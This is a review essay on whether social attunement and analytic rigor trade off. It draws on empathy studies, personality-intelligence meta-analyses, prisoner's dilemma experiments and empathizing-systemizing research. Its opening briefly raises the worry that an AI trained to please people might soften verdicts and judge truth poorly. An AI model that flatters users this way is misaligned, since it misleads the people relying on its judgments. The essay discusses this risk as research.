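# Do Social Attunement and Analytic Rigor Trade Off? Evidence from Humans, Animals and AI

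## What would it mean for social attunement and analytic rigor to trade off?

Social attunement loosely means how well a person, animal or AI works out what others think and feel, how much it cares what happens to them, and how far it adjusts its behavior to suit them. Analytic rigor, used just as loosely, means the ability to reason correctly and the disposition to follow the reasoning even when the answer is unwelcome. People commonly think the two trade off, and expect a charming colleague to be a little careless with facts and a brilliant one to be a little inconsiderate. Psychologists, neuroscientists, animal behavior researchers and, more recently, researchers who train language models have gathered evidence on whether this is true.

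Whether the two trade off matters in practice for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. A system that has learned to please people might judge truth poorly, and a rigorous one might not care about people. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026) worries about both outcomes and tentatively favors building a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" instead.

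### The parts of social attunement

Psychologists call reading minds social cognition or theory of mind, and research on empathy has long distinguished it from caring. Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, define cognitive empathy as correctly identifying and understanding what others feel, and affective empathy as sharing the feeling. Sharing a feeling is not quite the same as caring about the person, since someone who finds another's distress painful can just leave the room, but most studies of caring still rely on affective empathy. Adjusting ranges from using a tactful tone to conformity, which means changing one's stated or actual judgment to match other people's.

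Social attunement can mean reading other people's feelings, adjusting to them, or caring about them, and a person can do one of these without the others. Consider a man who sells worthless investments to pensioners. Within minutes he knows which client is lonely and which one fears outliving her savings, and he changes his voice and pitch for each, but he feels no guilt about harming them. An engineer tells a client, in front of the client's boss, that the design will crack. She doesn't notice the embarrassment she has caused, but she stays until midnight to help fix the drawings because the thought of someone getting hurt bothers her. Which of them is more socially attuned depends on which meaning we use. We also can't tell from these descriptions how well either person reasons. The salesman, for example, may be excellent at arithmetic, since his work probably requires it.

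There is some evidence that people can have trouble caring about others' feelings without having trouble working out what others think, and vice versa. Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16, including 21 with psychopathic tendencies (antisocial behavior together with callous, unemotional traits), 21 with autism and 31 comparison boys. To measure how well the boys worked out what others think, the researchers told them a story about hidden chocolate and asked where one character thought another would look for it. They also had the boys describe animated triangles that seemed to trick each other. To measure caring, they asked how much the boys would mind if a peer they had hurt felt bad. The boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less empathy for victims than the comparison boys but did not differ significantly from them in working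 out what others think. The autistic boys were worse at working out what others think but did not differ significantly from the comparison boys in reported empathy for victims.

That mirror image is probably too neat. A study with 21 boys in a group could easily miss a modest deficit in mind-reading, and Burghart and colleagues point to two meta-analyses (studies that pool many earlier ones) that found clear deficits in both kinds of empathy in psychopathy, with affective empathy only slightly worse. The findings on autism also conflict. *Individuals with high levels of autistic traits* reports the expected split on a questionnaire. The 84 people high in such traits averaged 52.7 on cognitive empathy, against 59.8 for the 78 people low in them, while the two groups' affective scores were nearly identical. But *Empathy and Autism* reports that autistic people also had lower affective empathy,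 by about one standard deviation for other people's positive feelings and half of one for negative feelings, and that their scores varied more than those of non-autistic people. So the blunt engineer doesn't represent autistic people in general. The evidence does support the weaker claim that a group can differ from others more in reading people than in caring about them, or the reverse, which makes a score on one a poor stand-in for the other.

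Caring about people is also different from adjusting to them. Agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, combines the two as compassion and politeness. *Of Anchors & Sails* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) pooled a very large body of data on personality and cognitive ability. Compassion generally correlated with higher ability, and politeness correlated more weakly with lower ability. Agreeableness as a whole had almost no correlation with ability, possibly because the effects of its two halves cancel out.

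An adviser can adjust to someone by softening only the tone of a verdict or by softening the verdict itself. If "attunement" includes agreeing with people who are wrong, and "rigor" includes not doing so, the two conflict by definition and no experiment is necessary. The open question is whether reading people, caring about them or speaking to them gently makes an adviser more likely to soften the verdict.

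### Ability and disposition

Analytic rigor requires both the ability to reason well and the disposition to do so. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, count working memory, perceptual speed and efficient recall among the abilities, which are the kind that underlie IQ scores. Dispositions are more like habits, such as collecting information before making up one's mind or matching the strength of an opinion to the strength of the evidence. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* explains that people who are unwilling to think a problem through don't use the ability they have. Extra effort also doesn't help people who lack the ability.

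*Critical Thinking, Intelligence, and Unsubstantiated Beliefs* (Bensley, 2023) describes the case of Arthur Conan Doyle, who trained as a physician and invented Sherlock Holmes. He believed that a medium had put him in touch with his dead son, though his friend Harry Houdini had warned him about the tricks mediums used. He also believed in fairies because of some children's photographs. Yet he was properly skeptical when he reported on a new theory of tuberculosis, a disease his own wife had. Presumably he was equally intelligent each time but less willing to doubt the medium and the photographs.

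The distinction between ability and disposition matters because social pressure could easily affect disposition alone. A committee member who sees the flaw in a plan but says nothing has not lost any ability to reason, and a written test the next morning would show no deficit. A record of what she said in the meeting also could not show that she was unable to reason.

Disposition is harder to measure than ability. Stanovich and Toplak have spent 25 years on a questionnaire for "actively open-minded thinking", with items such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" (disagreement earns points). Scores predict performance on many reasoning problems, often even after researchers control for cognitive ability. But they do not predict who avoids myside bias, the tendency to look for and weigh evidence in favor of what one wants to be true. Cognitive ability does not predict this well either.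 Bensley describes a study in which students with higher and lower scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, differed little in how far they favored their own side. Stanovich and Toplak suspect that the bias depends more on the belief than on the person, since someone who shows a lot of it on one topic does not reliably show it on another. A wish to please would first threaten a person's willingness to follow an argument to a conclusion they dislike. If Stanovich and Toplak are right, that willingness is hardly a stable trait, and a questionnaire on open-mindedness will measure it poorly.

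### Four meanings of "trade-off"

People use the word for at least four different claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Meaning | The claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Population correlation | Across many minds, those higher on one trait tend to be lower on the other | Scores on both traits from a large sample of minds, with a negative correlation between them |
| Momentary competition | Within one mind, one kind of thinking suppresses the other at that moment | The same mind does worse at one task while it is busy with the other |
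| Capacity limit | A mind must divide a fixed stock of neurons, parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) or training between two abilities | With the stock unchanged, a gain in one ability brings a loss in the other, and a bigger stock eases the loss |
| Training side effect | Training toward one trait shifts the other, although nothing forces the system to choose | An experiment in which training moves both traits, while a different recipe moves only the intended one |

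None of these implies any of the others. Suppose that half the schools in a country drill logic and the other half drill teamwork. Their graduates will show a negative correlation between the two skills, even though neither skill interferes with the other and every graduate has the room and the opportunity to learn both. *The Rate-Size Trade-Off Structures Intraspecific Variation in Daphnia ambigua Life History Parameters* cites oak trees in which growth and reproduction were negatively correlated because the climate was driving both, not because one limited the other.

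Two abilities can compete in the moment even if they are positively correlated across people. *Person, Population, Mechanism* retells an example about typists, in which fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones even though each typist makes more errors when typing faster. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) describes the same reversal in mental tests, where quick people tend to be accurate too, but anyone who hurries loses accuracy. Similarly, people who read others well might be better than average at logic and still do worse at it while a friend is crying beside them. Competition in the moment also doesn't show that a person lacks the capacity for both abilities. Bilingual people, for example, are fluent in two languages although they speak only one at a time.

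A capacity limit can force a trade-off within each individual even when the two traits correlate positively across individuals. Suppose each individual has a total budget T and spends a share b of it on one trait and the rest on the other, so that the traits equal bT and (1 − b)T. If everyone has the same budget and only the shares differ, the traits correlate perfectly and negatively. If everyone splits the budget the same way and only the budgets differ, the traits correlate perfectly and positively, though each individual still has to divide a limited budget. This is the core of what biologists call the Y model. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* explains that, under this model, a trade-off shows up across individuals only when allocation varies more than total resources do.

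Richardson and Smiseth (2018), in *Effects of variation in resource acquisition during different stages*, found a trade-off that depended on food supply in burying beetles, which raise their larvae on a dead mouse. Across all the females in the experiment, the number of larvae and their size were unrelated. Among females with a small carcass (3 to 8 grams), more larvae meant smaller larvae. Among those with a large one (23 to 28 grams), this trade-off disappeared, and 90 of 106 broods left before they had finished the meat. Similarly, training a mind in one skill need not damage another if the mind has spare capacity. Even when capacity is limited, the two skills need not interfere with each other in the moment. Two departments that share a fixed floor area can work at the same time without disturbing each other, though one can grow only if the other shrinks.

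A training side effect requires none of this. A firm that rewards its sales trainees for warmth and optimistic forecasts will produce warm people who forecast badly, but it would get both warmth and accuracy if it rewarded accurate forecasts instead. A side effect is the result of an intervention, so correlations among minds that haven't been trained can mislead us about it, even about its direction. For example, Kievit and colleagues note that people with higher childhood IQs tend to drink more as adults, but drinking does not raise IQ.

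### How to read a correlation

A correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in one trait that a straight-line prediction from the other trait accounts for. Variance measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. An r of −0.1 accounts for 1 percent of the variance, and an r of +0.2 accounts for 4 percent.

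Most people find a probability easier to picture. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, ask how likely someone who is above average on one trait is to be above average on the other. Their example is height: fathers' and sons' heights correlated at 0.4 in a classic data set, which means that a taller-than-average father had a 63 percent chance of a taller-than-average son. When the two traits jointly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, average and median coincide and the chance is

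1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from a simple picture. Put both traits on a standard scale with average 0, and write the second as r times the first plus √(1 − r²) times an independent random part. Now plot each person by their first trait and their random part. The cloud of points is round, so every direction from the center is equally likely. People above the median on the first trait fill one half of the plane. People above it on the second fill another half, at an angle of arccos(r) to the first. The overlap is a wedge of π − arccos(r) radians out of the π radians in a half-plane, and that fraction equals the formula above.

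For r = −0.1, the arcsine is about −0.100. Dividing by π gives −0.032, and adding 0.5 gives a chance of about 47 percent. So of 100 people above the median in analytic rigor, about 47 would also be above the median on the social trait, compared with 50 if the traits were unrelated. For r = +0.2, the arcsine is about 0.201 and the chance is about 56 percent. In both cases, knowing that someone is above the median in rigor makes a guess about their social trait only a little better than a coin toss.

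A correlation of 0.3 is medium by Jacob Cohen's older rule of thumb but large by the newer benchmarks that Stanek and Ones use, under which 0.1 is small but potentially consequential in the long run. Small correlations matter more at the extremes than near the middle. By Liu and colleagues' figures, if two traits correlate at 0.14, someone in the top tenth on one has a 15 percent chance of being in the top tenth on the other, compared with 10 percent if the traits were unrelated. If the correlation is −0.14, that person has a 15 percent chance of being in the bottom tenth on the other trait.

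## Are agreeable or socially perceptive people worse at reasoning?

Psychologists have compared the personality questionnaires and intelligence test scores of hundreds of thousands of people. On average, agreeable people do about as well on the intelligence tests as disagreeable people, and people who are good at reading others do somewhat better than those who are not. These results don't support the belief that brilliant people tend to be inconsiderate.

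### Agreeableness and intelligence

Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to the Big Five personality trait "agreeableness"?*, cite several meta-analyses that found a very low correlation between intelligence and agreeableness, or none. In their own sample of 493 people, IQ and agreeableness correlated at 0.12. One of the meta-analyses they cite, by Anglim and colleagues (2022), pooled 272 samples with 162,636 people. In that analysis, intelligence correlated at 0.20 with openness (curiosity and an interest in ideas and art) and at −0.09 with neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and low moods).

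A larger analysis by Stanek and Ones, *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability* (2023), covers 60,690 relations between personality traits and abilities, with data from millions of people. Their *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (2023), in the tables that accompany *Of Anchors & Sails*, reports a correlation of −0.01 between agreeableness and general mental ability, from 375 samples and 329,621 people. The correlations with general mental ability were 0.26 for openness and −0.08 for neuroticism.

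Stanek and Ones corrected these figures for unreliability. Anyone who takes a test twice will get slightly different scores, because of lucky guesses, tiredness or a misread question. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from stable differences between people and not from this noise. Random noise widens the spread of scores on both tests but does nothing to make them rise and fall together, so it pulls the correlation toward zero:

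observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities gives an estimate of what two perfectly reliable tests would show. If both tests have a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.25. The correction helps show how two traits are related, but it exaggerates how well an actual score on one test predicts a score on the other. It also barely changes a correlation near zero. For agreeableness and general ability, the correlation was −0.01 both before and after correction.

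Strong correlations in opposite directions in different groups could still average out to −0.01. Stanek and Ones therefore calculated an 80 percent credibility interval, the range that should contain the middle 80 percent of true correlations across settings. For agreeableness, it runs from −0.12 to 0.09. Converted to probabilities, this means that a person above the median in general ability has about a 46 percent chance of being above the median in agreeableness at the lower end of the range, and about a 53 percent chance at the upper end. So there may be a slight trade-off in some groups and a slight tendency for the traits to go together in others.

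### Compassion and politeness

The results for the two halves of agreeableness are less clear-cut. Besides general ability, the table below covers fluid ability, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge, and two of its components, induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples) and deduction (working out what follows from stated premises). All the correlations are corrected for unreliability.

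| Trait | Ability | Samples | People | Correlation | 80% credibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | General | 375 | 329,621 | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | Fluid | 99 | 79,433 | −0.04 | −0.14 to 0.05 |
| Agreeableness | Induction | 242 | 316,495 | −0.02 | −0.11 to 0.07 |
| Agreeableness | Deduction | 67 | 74,865 | −0.01 | −0.09 to 0.06 |
| Compassion | General | 17 | 357,568 | 0.26 | 0.24 to 0.28 |
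| Compassion | Fluid | 42 | 41,967 | −0.07 | −0.09 to −0.04 |
| Compassion | Induction | 40 | 385,883 | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.20 |
| Politeness | General | 15 | 7,747 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Politeness | Fluid | 2 | 919 | 0.02 | −0.28 to 0.32 |
| Politeness | Induction | 11 | 73,945 | −0.12 | −0.14 to −0.10 |

Compassion correlates positively with general ability, as strongly as openness does, but most of the people behind that figure probably came from one enormous sample. The 17 compassion samples average 21,000 people each, while the politeness samples average about 500. One dominant sample would also explain the very narrow credibility interval, because differences among the other samples would barely affect it. Two neighboring traits in the same tables, tender-mindedness and nurturance, correlated with general ability at only −0.05 and 0.02.

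The compassion figure also doesn't fit the one for agreeableness as a whole. Suppose compassion and politeness correlate with each other at 0.5 and count equally toward agreeableness. Agreeableness should then correlate with general ability at (0.26 + 0.00)/√3, or about 0.15, but the actual figure is −0.01. The same calculation fits better for induction, where compassion (0.13) and politeness (−0.12) nearly cancel, matching the near-zero correlation for agreeableness as a whole. But the 0.13 probably depends on the same very large sample, since the 40 samples behind it contain only slightly more people in total than that one sample.

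Compassion may therefore go with slightly higher or slightly lower ability, depending on the sample and the tests. The evidence that polite people reason worse is limited to induction, and the correlation is small (−0.12). At that correlation, a polite person would have about a 46 percent chance of scoring above the median in induction. The tests measure ability, so they don't show whether a polite person would keep quiet about a flaw in a friend's argument.

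### Reading other people

A person can be agreeable without being perceptive, so whether skill at reading people comes at the expense of other reasoning is a separate question. Some tests of emotional intelligence are questionnaires in which people report how well they handle emotions. Others contain problems with right and wrong answers, such as naming the emotion in a face or predicting how someone will feel after bad news. Tests of the second kind are fairer to compare with an intelligence test.

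*The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) collects correlations from earlier meta-analyses. Cognitive ability had zero correlation with agreeableness. Its correlation with emotional intelligence was 0.25 when people were tested by solving problems, but only 0.06 when they filled out questionnaires. The 0.25 figure comes from a 2010 meta-analysis by Joseph and Newman.

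Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, analyzed 87 studies with 24,627 participants, mostly college students. They sorted tests into those about people (social and emotional problems, or problems about personality), those about things (numbers, shapes and abstract patterns) and mixed ones such as vocabulary and reading. After correction for unreliability, tests about people correlated at 0.29 with tests about things, 0.36 with mixed tests and 0.43 with one another. Tests about things correlated at 0.74 with one another. So reasoning about people is a partly separate skill, but people who are better at it also tend to be better at mathematics and abstract puzzles. A correlation of 0.29 means that someone above the median in one kind of reasoning has about a 59 percent chance of being above it in the other.

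Some of this overlap may come from language. Many tests of how well someone understands people use written stories or answer choices with only slightly different meanings, so a large vocabulary helps regardless of social skill. The clearest example is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, the most popular measure of mind-reading in adults. It shows photographs of the area around a person's eyes and asks which of several words, such as "irritated" or "playful", best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Someone who reads the expression correctly can still choose the wrong answer if they don't know the word for it.

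*Sty in the Mind's Eye* (2021) pooled 61 studies of the Eyes test with 8,611 people. Scores correlated with vocabulary at 0.25, or 0.32 after correction. They correlated more strongly with other tests of emotion recognition (0.48 corrected) than with other tests of mind-reading (0.39), so the Eyes test may measure emotion recognition more than reasoning about what people believe. *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test* found stronger links with vocabulary, 0.49 and 0.62 in two studies, using a statistical model that separates the underlying abilities from measurement error. Peterson and Miller (2012), in *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences*, gave 42 students the Eyes test, an IQ test and a test of memory for faces. Verbal IQ predicted their Eyes scores but memory for faces didn't, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of face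 memory. *A multi-site psychometric evaluation of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* tested 640 students and found that those more familiar with the words on the test scored higher.

Other tests of emotional ability have a similar weakness. According to *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence*, understanding how emotions arise and change is the emotional skill most closely linked to acquired knowledge and vocabulary. The link may be partly due to the tests asking about emotions in words, but people also learn much of what they know about emotions through language.

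Bryan and Mayer's averages allow a rough estimate of how much shared verbal skill matters. Call tests about people P, tests about things T and the mixed, largely verbal tests V. Their correlations were 0.29 for P and T, 0.36 for P and V, and 0.43 for T and V. The correlation between P and T among people with the same score on V is then

(0.29 − 0.36 × 0.43) / √((1 − 0.36²)(1 − 0.43²)) ≈ 0.16

Holding verbal ability fixed thus removes nearly half the correlation and leaves it positive. This estimate is crude, because the three averages come from different sets of studies and the mixed tests include some memory tests. Controlling for verbal ability may also remove too much, since verbal reasoning is part of intelligence. But even if verbal skill explained the whole correlation, the remaining correlation would be zero, whereas a trade-off requires a negative one.

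A positive correlation across people rules out the idea that socially perceptive people are generally poor reasoners. It is still compatible with a capacity limit within each person, as in the Y model.

*The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* offers little evidence that cold manipulators are the best at reading others. Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate people for selfish ends, correlated at −0.31 with scores on emotional intelligence problems and at 0.03 with cognitive ability. For psychopathy, the correlations were −0.23 and −0.06. Agreeable people did slightly better than average on the emotional problems (0.20). A smaller study, *Enhancing the Prediction of Emotionally Intelligent Behavior*, found no significant link between agreeableness and either these problems or the Eyes test, although verbal reasoning correlated at 0.35 with both.

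### Cooperation in repeated games

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied how people treat one another when money is at stake, which test scores don't show. They recruited 792 participants at the University of Warwick, who took personality questionnaires and Raven's matrices, a test of abstract patterns. Two days later, the participants played games for money. The researchers separated higher and lower scorers on the pattern test in some sessions, grouped people by agreeableness or conscientiousness in others, and mixed participants in the rest. They didn't tell participants how they had formed the groups.

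The main game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 48 points, and if both defect, each earns 25. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator earns 12. After every round there was a 75 percent chance that the same pair would play another, so on average three more rounds followed. A player who defects against a cooperative partner gains 2 points in that round, but if the partner responds by defecting from then on, the player earns 23 fewer points in each later round, or an average of 69 fewer in total.

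Groups with high pattern-test scores and groups with low scores began by cooperating about equally often. With experience, the high-scoring groups reached cooperation rates of 80 to 90 percent, while the low-scoring groups stayed at about 40 percent and earned less. In the mixed sessions, cooperation rose among both high and low scorers and their earnings converged toward the end, so the high scorers evidently weren't profiting by exploiting the low scorers.

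Proto and colleagues found several signs that intelligent people weren't kinder than others. High and low scorers gave similar answers when asked afterward whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50 percent, both high- and low-scoring groups cooperated little, except in one high-scoring session.

The payoffs help explain why. Compare a player who always defects with one who starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. With a 75 percent chance of continuing, a pairing lasts four rounds on average. Two copiers earn 192 points each, and two defectors 100 each. When a copier meets a defector, the copier earns 12 + 3 × 25 = 87 and the defector 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. If a share p of the other players are copiers, copying pays better when

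192p + 87(1 − p) > 125p + 100(1 − p)

which holds if p is above about 16 percent. With a 50 percent chance of continuing, a pairing lasts only two rounds on average and the threshold rises to about 38 percent. Cooperating is then a much riskier bet on what strangers will do, and intelligent players were mostly as unwilling as anyone else to make it.

Much of the high-scoring groups' advantage came from carrying out a plan consistently. After a round in which both players had cooperated, low scorers were more likely to defect, which earned them 2 extra points but put cooperation in later rounds at risk. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. They tested this explanation with two games in which breaking an established agreement brings no immediate gain, and found that high and low scorers kept to their agreements equally well.

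Agreeableness, by contrast, mattered mainly at the start. In the first round, before anyone had learned how others behaved, agreeable groups cooperated roughly 10 percent more than disagreeable ones, whereas intelligence made no difference. The gap shrank as players learned about one another, and in the long run it was small.

*Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025) replicated a later experiment by the same researchers. Intelligence again did not correlate with cooperation in the first period. More intelligent players were more likely to make their cooperation conditional on their partner's, and made fewer errors in following their strategies.

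The advantage also depends on what players know about each other. When Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. In another game, where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best. Intelligence in these experiments helped people see their long-term interest, which was often to cooperate and sometimes to impose their preferences on others.

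### Can we trust self-reports of agreeableness?

Nearly all the evidence on agreeableness comes from self-report questionnaires, with statements such as "I am sensitive to other people's needs." Callous people may not know they are callous, or may not admit it, so perhaps a real trade-off exists and the questionnaires are too inaccurate to detect it.

Agreeableness questionnaires would have to be extremely poor to hide a correlation of that size. Suppose that real agreeableness and intelligence correlate at −0.3, and that questionnaire scores correlate with real agreeableness at v. If the questionnaire's errors are unrelated to intelligence, its scores will correlate with intelligence at −0.3v. To get −0.01, v would have to be about 0.03, which would make the questionnaire almost worthless. But in experiments by Proto and colleagues, questionnaire scores predicted what people did with real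 money. The odds of cooperating in the first round were about 4.5 times as high for a more agreeable person as for a less agreeable one, after the researchers allowed for differences between sessions.

Errors that do depend on intelligence are harder to dismiss. If clever people were better at presenting themselves as kind, they could inflate their agreeableness scores just enough to cancel a negative correlation. Adjusting for unreliability wouldn't help, because it corrects only for random error. Ratings by friends or colleagues would be a better check than more self-report questionnaires. Still, the bias would have to be about the right size in many different samples to keep producing average correlations near zero.

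Self-reports are much weaker evidence of how well people read others. In *Sty in the Mind's Eye*, scores on the Eyes test correlated at only 0.14 with self-reported cognitive empathy, though the Eyes test isn't perfect either.

### Why the stereotype persists

In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht examined data on about 200,000 people from 30 countries and found that cynics, who believe that self-interest drives everyone, generally did worse on tests of cognitive ability and academic competency. This fits Stanek and Ones' figures, in which general ability correlated at −0.17 with suspiciousness and at 0.09 with trust. Stavrova and Ehlebracht also found, in four studies, that laypeople nevertheless tend to expect cynics to be more intelligent.

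Even if the correlation between agreeableness and intelligence is zero, many brilliant people will fit the stereotype of being disagreeable. Suppose a city has a million adults and we call the top 1 percent in intelligence, or 10,000 people, brilliant. If the two traits are unrelated, 1,000 of these people will be among the most disagreeable tenth of the city and another 1,000 will be among the most agreeable tenth. Their colleagues will tell more stories about the disagreeable ones. To judge whether the traits are related, one would also have to count the 99,000 people in the most disagreeable tenth who aren't brilliant.

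The stereotype may also contain a small truth about modesty. In Stanek and Ones' tables, modesty correlated with general ability at −0.13, a stronger correlation than for agreeableness as a whole. People who know they are usually right, and show it, can seem disagreeable even if they are as kind as anyone else. In Proto and colleagues' experiments, the high-scoring groups were, if anything, quicker to defect against a partner who had just defected. Someone who saw only those rounds might think them ruthless, although they cooperated more over the whole session.

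Finally, people don't meet a random sample of the population. A firm that hires anyone who is brilliant or charming will have a staff in which the two traits seem to trade off, even if they are unrelated among the applicants.

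## Does thinking about people compete with thinking about systems?

Agreeableness and general intelligence don't conflict, but they are broad traits, and two narrower traits still could. In the best-known theory about such a pair, University of Cambridge psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen proposes that people differ in how strongly they are driven to understand other people and to understand systems that follow rules. He and some colleagues have argued that the two drives compete in the brain, so that people with more of one tend to have less of the other. Some neuroscientists separately claim that anyone thinking about a machine temporarily suppresses the part of the brain used to think about minds.

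### Empathizing and systemizing

Baron-Cohen calls the drive to understand people empathizing. It includes both identifying what someone thinks or feels and responding with a fitting emotion. Systemizing is the drive to work out the rules of a system, such as an engine or a railway timetable, or to build one. According to the theory, women on average empathize more, men on average systemize more, and autistic people on average show an exaggerated form of the male pattern. The sexes overlap a great deal. *Measuring Empathizing and Systemizing with a Large US Sample* (Wright and Skagerberg, 2012) reports that a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man on empathizing about 67 percent of the time, and the man would outscore the woman on systemizing about 63 percent of the time.

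Researchers measure the two drives with two questionnaires, the Empathy Quotient (EQ) and the Systemizing Quotient (SQ). *Creativity measured by divergent thinking* gives "I am good at predicting how someone will feel" as an example from the EQ and "I am fascinated by how machines work" as one from the SQ. The original versions each have 40 scored statements. A strong answer in the empathizing or systemizing direction earns 2 points, a slight one earns 1, and any other answer earns none, so scores range from 0 to 80. The average EQ score is about 44. Roughly half the statements award points for disagreement, so people can't get a high score by agreeing with everything.

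Greenberg, Warrier and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Empathizing–Systemizing theory of sex differences*, sort people into five "brain types" by the difference between their systemizing (S) and empathizing (E) scores. They subtract the average from each score, divide by the maximum possible score, and compute D = S − E. The middle 30 percent of people on D are "balanced". The 32.5 percent just below them are "Type E", the 32.5 percent just above them are "Type S", and the last 2.5 percent at each end are the extreme types. Because these boundaries are percentiles, a large population will always contain all five types in these proportions, even if everyone fills out the questionnaires at random. The types are useful for comparing groups, but their existence isn't evidence for the theory.

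The labels can also be misleading. Wright and Skagerberg used a similar method and found that 17 percent of people classed as Type S had below-average systemizing scores. These people got the label because their empathizing scores were even lower.

### Do the two scores trade off?

*Empathizing and systemizing in males, females and autism* (Goldenfeld, Baron-Cohen and colleagues, 2007) tested whether the drives to empathize and systemize compete by reanalyzing the scores of 277 people from the general population and 47 autistic people. Men scored about 7 points higher than women on the Systemizing Quotient, and women scored about 8 points higher than men on the Empathy Quotient, so their combined scores were almost the same. Goldenfeld and colleagues concluded that the two drives compete in the brain, perhaps because space in the cortex is limited or because both depend on the same hormone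 before birth.

Equal totals don't show this. Suppose one town gets more rain in winter and another gets more in summer, and their yearly totals are the same. It doesn't follow that a wet winter in either town makes the next summer dry. Competition between the drives should instead produce a negative correlation among people of the same sex. Goldenfeld and colleagues give no correlation, but their other figures allow a rough guess. They define D as (S − E)/2 and the combined score C as (S + E)/2, so S = C + D and E = C − D, and therefore

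covariance of S and E = variance of C − variance of D

The two scores trade off only if people differ more in D than in C. The reported spread was 0.011 for C and 0.006 for D among the women, and 0.012 for C and 0.011 for D among the men. Goldenfeld and colleagues label these figures standard deviations, but they are so small that they are probably standard errors. The comparison within each group is the same either way. So the scores seem to have risen together among the women and to have been almost unrelated among the men. They traded off only in the autistic group, where the spread was 0.010 for C and 0.018 for D.

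Other researchers have measured the correlation directly in very different samples. Most of Greenberg and colleagues' participants came from a website for a British television program called "Are you autistic?", and a second group came from a website about music and personality. Nettle's *Empathizing and systemizing* recruited people through community web pages for American towns. Wright and Skagerberg used a survey company's panel of paid volunteers, and *Empathy, Autistic Tendencies, and Systemizing Tendencies* (Sindermann, Cooper and Montag, 2019) tested mostly students in Germany. Two studies of mathematics also included both questionnaires. In *The Empathizing-Systemizing Theory, Social Abilities, and Mathematical Achievement in Children* (Escovar, Rosenberg-Lee and colleagues, 2016), parents answered about their children, and in *Differential Contributions of Empathy to Math Achievement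 in Women and Men* (Ghazy, Ratner and Rosenberg-Lee, 2019), American students filled them out.

| Study | Non-autistic sample | People | Correlation of EQ and SQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg and colleagues, main sample | Visitors to a website about autism | 634,955 | −0.21 |
| Greenberg and colleagues, second sample | Visitors to a website about music | about 14,000 | −0.02 (not significant) |
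| Nettle | Internet users, mostly American | 277 | −0.13 |
| Wright and Skagerberg | American survey panel | 5,186 | 0.22 |
| Sindermann and colleagues | Mostly students in Germany | 1,098 | 0.07 |
| Escovar and colleagues | Children aged 7 to 12 | 112 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Ghazy and colleagues | American students | 142 | 0.33 |

These correlations differ in sign. At a correlation of −0.21, someone above the median in systemizing has a 43 percent chance of being above the median in empathizing, and at 0.22 the chance is 57 percent.

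Part of the disagreement comes from who is in the sample. When two groups differ in opposite directions on two traits, mixing them pushes the correlation down. If a share p of the people belong to one group, mixing changes the covariance by

p(1 − p) × (gap on one trait) × (gap on the other)

with the gaps in standard deviations and a minus sign if they run in opposite directions. In Sindermann and colleagues' sample, the correlation was 0.23 among men and 0.12 among women, yet only 0.07 when they pooled the two. About 28 percent of the participants were men. They scored 0.81 standard deviations lower on the EQ than the women and 0.52 higher on the SQ, so mixing the sexes lowers the covariance by 0.28 × 0.72 × 0.81 × 0.52, or about 0.08. That is almost exactly the drop from a within-sex average of about 0.15.

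By the same arithmetic, sex differences account for only about 0.03 of the −0.21 correlation in Greenberg and colleagues' main sample, where they were smaller. The television program may matter more. More than 5 percent of the participants reported an autism diagnosis, compared with about 1 percent of the population. They were excluded from the correlation, but many others presumably visited the site because they suspected they were autistic. If such people made up a fifth of the sample, and scored 1.5 standard deviations lower than everyone else on empathizing and half a standard deviation higher on systemizing, this alone would produce a correlation of about −0.10. A fifth is probably too many, so recruitment may explain some of the −0.21 but is unlikely to explain all of it. The correlation was close to zero in the second sample, where the recruitment didn't mention autism.

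The positive correlations may also be partly artificial, because on both questionnaires someone who tends to give strong answers earns 2 points on items where a more cautious person earns 1. This could hide a mild trade-off. But if the two drives competed for a fixed amount of brain, the correlation would be strongly and consistently negative, and it isn't strongly negative in any of these samples. Greenberg and colleagues describe empathizing and systemizing as largely separate dimensions.

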